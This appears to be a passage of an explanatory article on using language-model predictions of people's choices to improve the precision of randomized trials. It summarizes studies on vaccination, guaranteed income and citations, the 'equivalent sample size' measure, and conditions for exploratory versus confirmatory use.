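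A regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines gave gains of 9–15%, within three percentage points of the best language model's for every treatment. GPT-4o gave gains of 6–11% without any training on the trial. Its predicted vaccination rates were inaccurate, but it ranked people fairly well, and the correction removed the error in the overall level.

The gains came from using each person's predicted probability of vaccination. When Batistoni and colleagues instead drew a yes or no from each probability, as if simulating a participant, the average gain for the models trained on the pilot fell from 10% to 2%.

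In Ghana, the predictions produced no detectable gain. Spreading the measured participants over all the villages, instead of measuring everyone in a few, would have reduced the standard error by 31–41%, because people in the same village tended to make the same choice.

Other studies of human behavior have found gains similar to Sweden's. Hullman and colleagues cite one in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions. They also ask whether researchers with enough human data to measure a model's error would be just as happy to use that data alone. For gains of this size, the answer may often be yes, unless each additional participant is expensive.

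Chernozhukov and colleagues found larger gains in the American guaranteed-income trial. In repeated samples, they used the outcomes of only 10% of participants and had a language model predict each person's outcome with $1,000 a month and with $50. Across fourteen outcomes, the variance fell by 8.5% to 42.7%, equivalent to a sample 9% to 75% larger. The comparison was with an estimate from the 10% alone, so a simple regression on participants' background might have achieved some of the same gain.

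Predictions can help even when researchers know every outcome, as the charity does with donations. If letter B happens to go to more generous people, its measured effect will be too high, and adjusting for predicted generosity removes part of the error. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini on data from three studies. When they asked the model directly, it predicted that none of 1,003 defendants would be arrested again, so they had it compare pairs of defendants and counted how often it picked each one.

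The comparisons didn't help in the experiment with defendants. In a trial of an algebra course, where earlier test scores already predicted the results well, they helped as much as adding 3% more participants. The gains were larger in a trial of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations. There, the model read the papers' abstracts, which the usual statistical methods can't use directly. For papers in the journal *Science*, the comparisons helped as much as adding nearly 50% more papers.

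The papers date from 2007, so the model may have learned their citation counts, and predictions that reflect the results can bias the estimate. But the model's ratings of qualities such as the writing helped more than its direct predictions of citations, which is some evidence that it wasn't recalling the counts. A charity that keeps its donors' emails might gain more from having a model read them than from giving it the donors' ages and past gifts.

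### Equivalent sample size

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) expresses a model's knowledge as an equivalent sample size. This is the smallest number of human observations that an ordinary statistical method, trained only on those observations, would need to predict at least as well as the model.

GPT-4 was given descriptions of people in a long-running American household survey and asked to predict four facts about them. The table shows the lower end of the 95% range for the equivalent sample size, calculated with two statistical methods.

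| Outcome | Compared with a random forest | Compared with a penalized regression |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 590 | 676 |
| Drinking | 41 | 59 |
| Hourly wage | 17 | 20 |
| Smoking | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4's knowledge was worth data from at least 20 or so people for wages and about 600 for home ownership. For smoking, the researchers couldn't rule out that a statistical method trained on one person's data would predict as well as GPT-4. These figures depend on the method as well as the model, because a better method needs data from fewer people to match the model.

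An equivalent sample of 600 means that a researcher with no data could use the model to predict individuals about as well as a researcher with records of 600 people. It doesn't mean that the model can replace 600 participants in a trial. A charity with thousands of past donors on file may already do better with a regression. The figures are also for people's circumstances and habits, not treatment effects. Gao and colleagues explain how to define the measure for effects but don't report any values.

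### Exploratory and confirmatory use

Hullman and colleagues distinguish between exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses worth testing, and confirmatory research, which tests whether a hypothesis holds. In exploratory work, a researcher can use simulations to choose a design and then test it on people. The simulations only need to help the researcher choose better designs than they would have chosen otherwise. They can be biased, because the human study supplies the evidence.

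That can still fail when few ideas work. In Cui and colleagues' simulations, the highest rates of significant results were 81% for real effects and 83% for null ones. If 10 of 100 ideas work, a filter with those rates would keep about 8 of them, along with about 75 that don't work. The charity would do better to rank its ideas by predicted effect than to keep every idea with a significant simulated result.

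Confirmatory work is much more demanding if simulated answers replace human ones. Researchers often check a model against people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for this to be valid, one of which is that the model's training data contain none of the situations the researchers want to draw conclusions about.

The second condition is that the model's errors don't change the researchers' estimate. If a model predicts gifts that are $1 too high after letter B and $1 too low after the usual letter, its average error is zero, but it overestimates the letter's effect by $2. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which 95% confidence intervals based on a model's labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time, even though the model labeled 90% of cases correctly. They add that researchers who could be sure of meeting this condition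 would no longer need the simulation.

Prediction-powered inference needs neither condition. It assumes that the people measured and the people predicted come from the same population, or that researchers know how to reweight them, and that the model didn't train on data from either group. It also needs a human sample large enough to measure the model's error accurately. The charity can meet the first assumption by choosing whom to phone at random, although people who don't answer could still make the sample unrepresentative.
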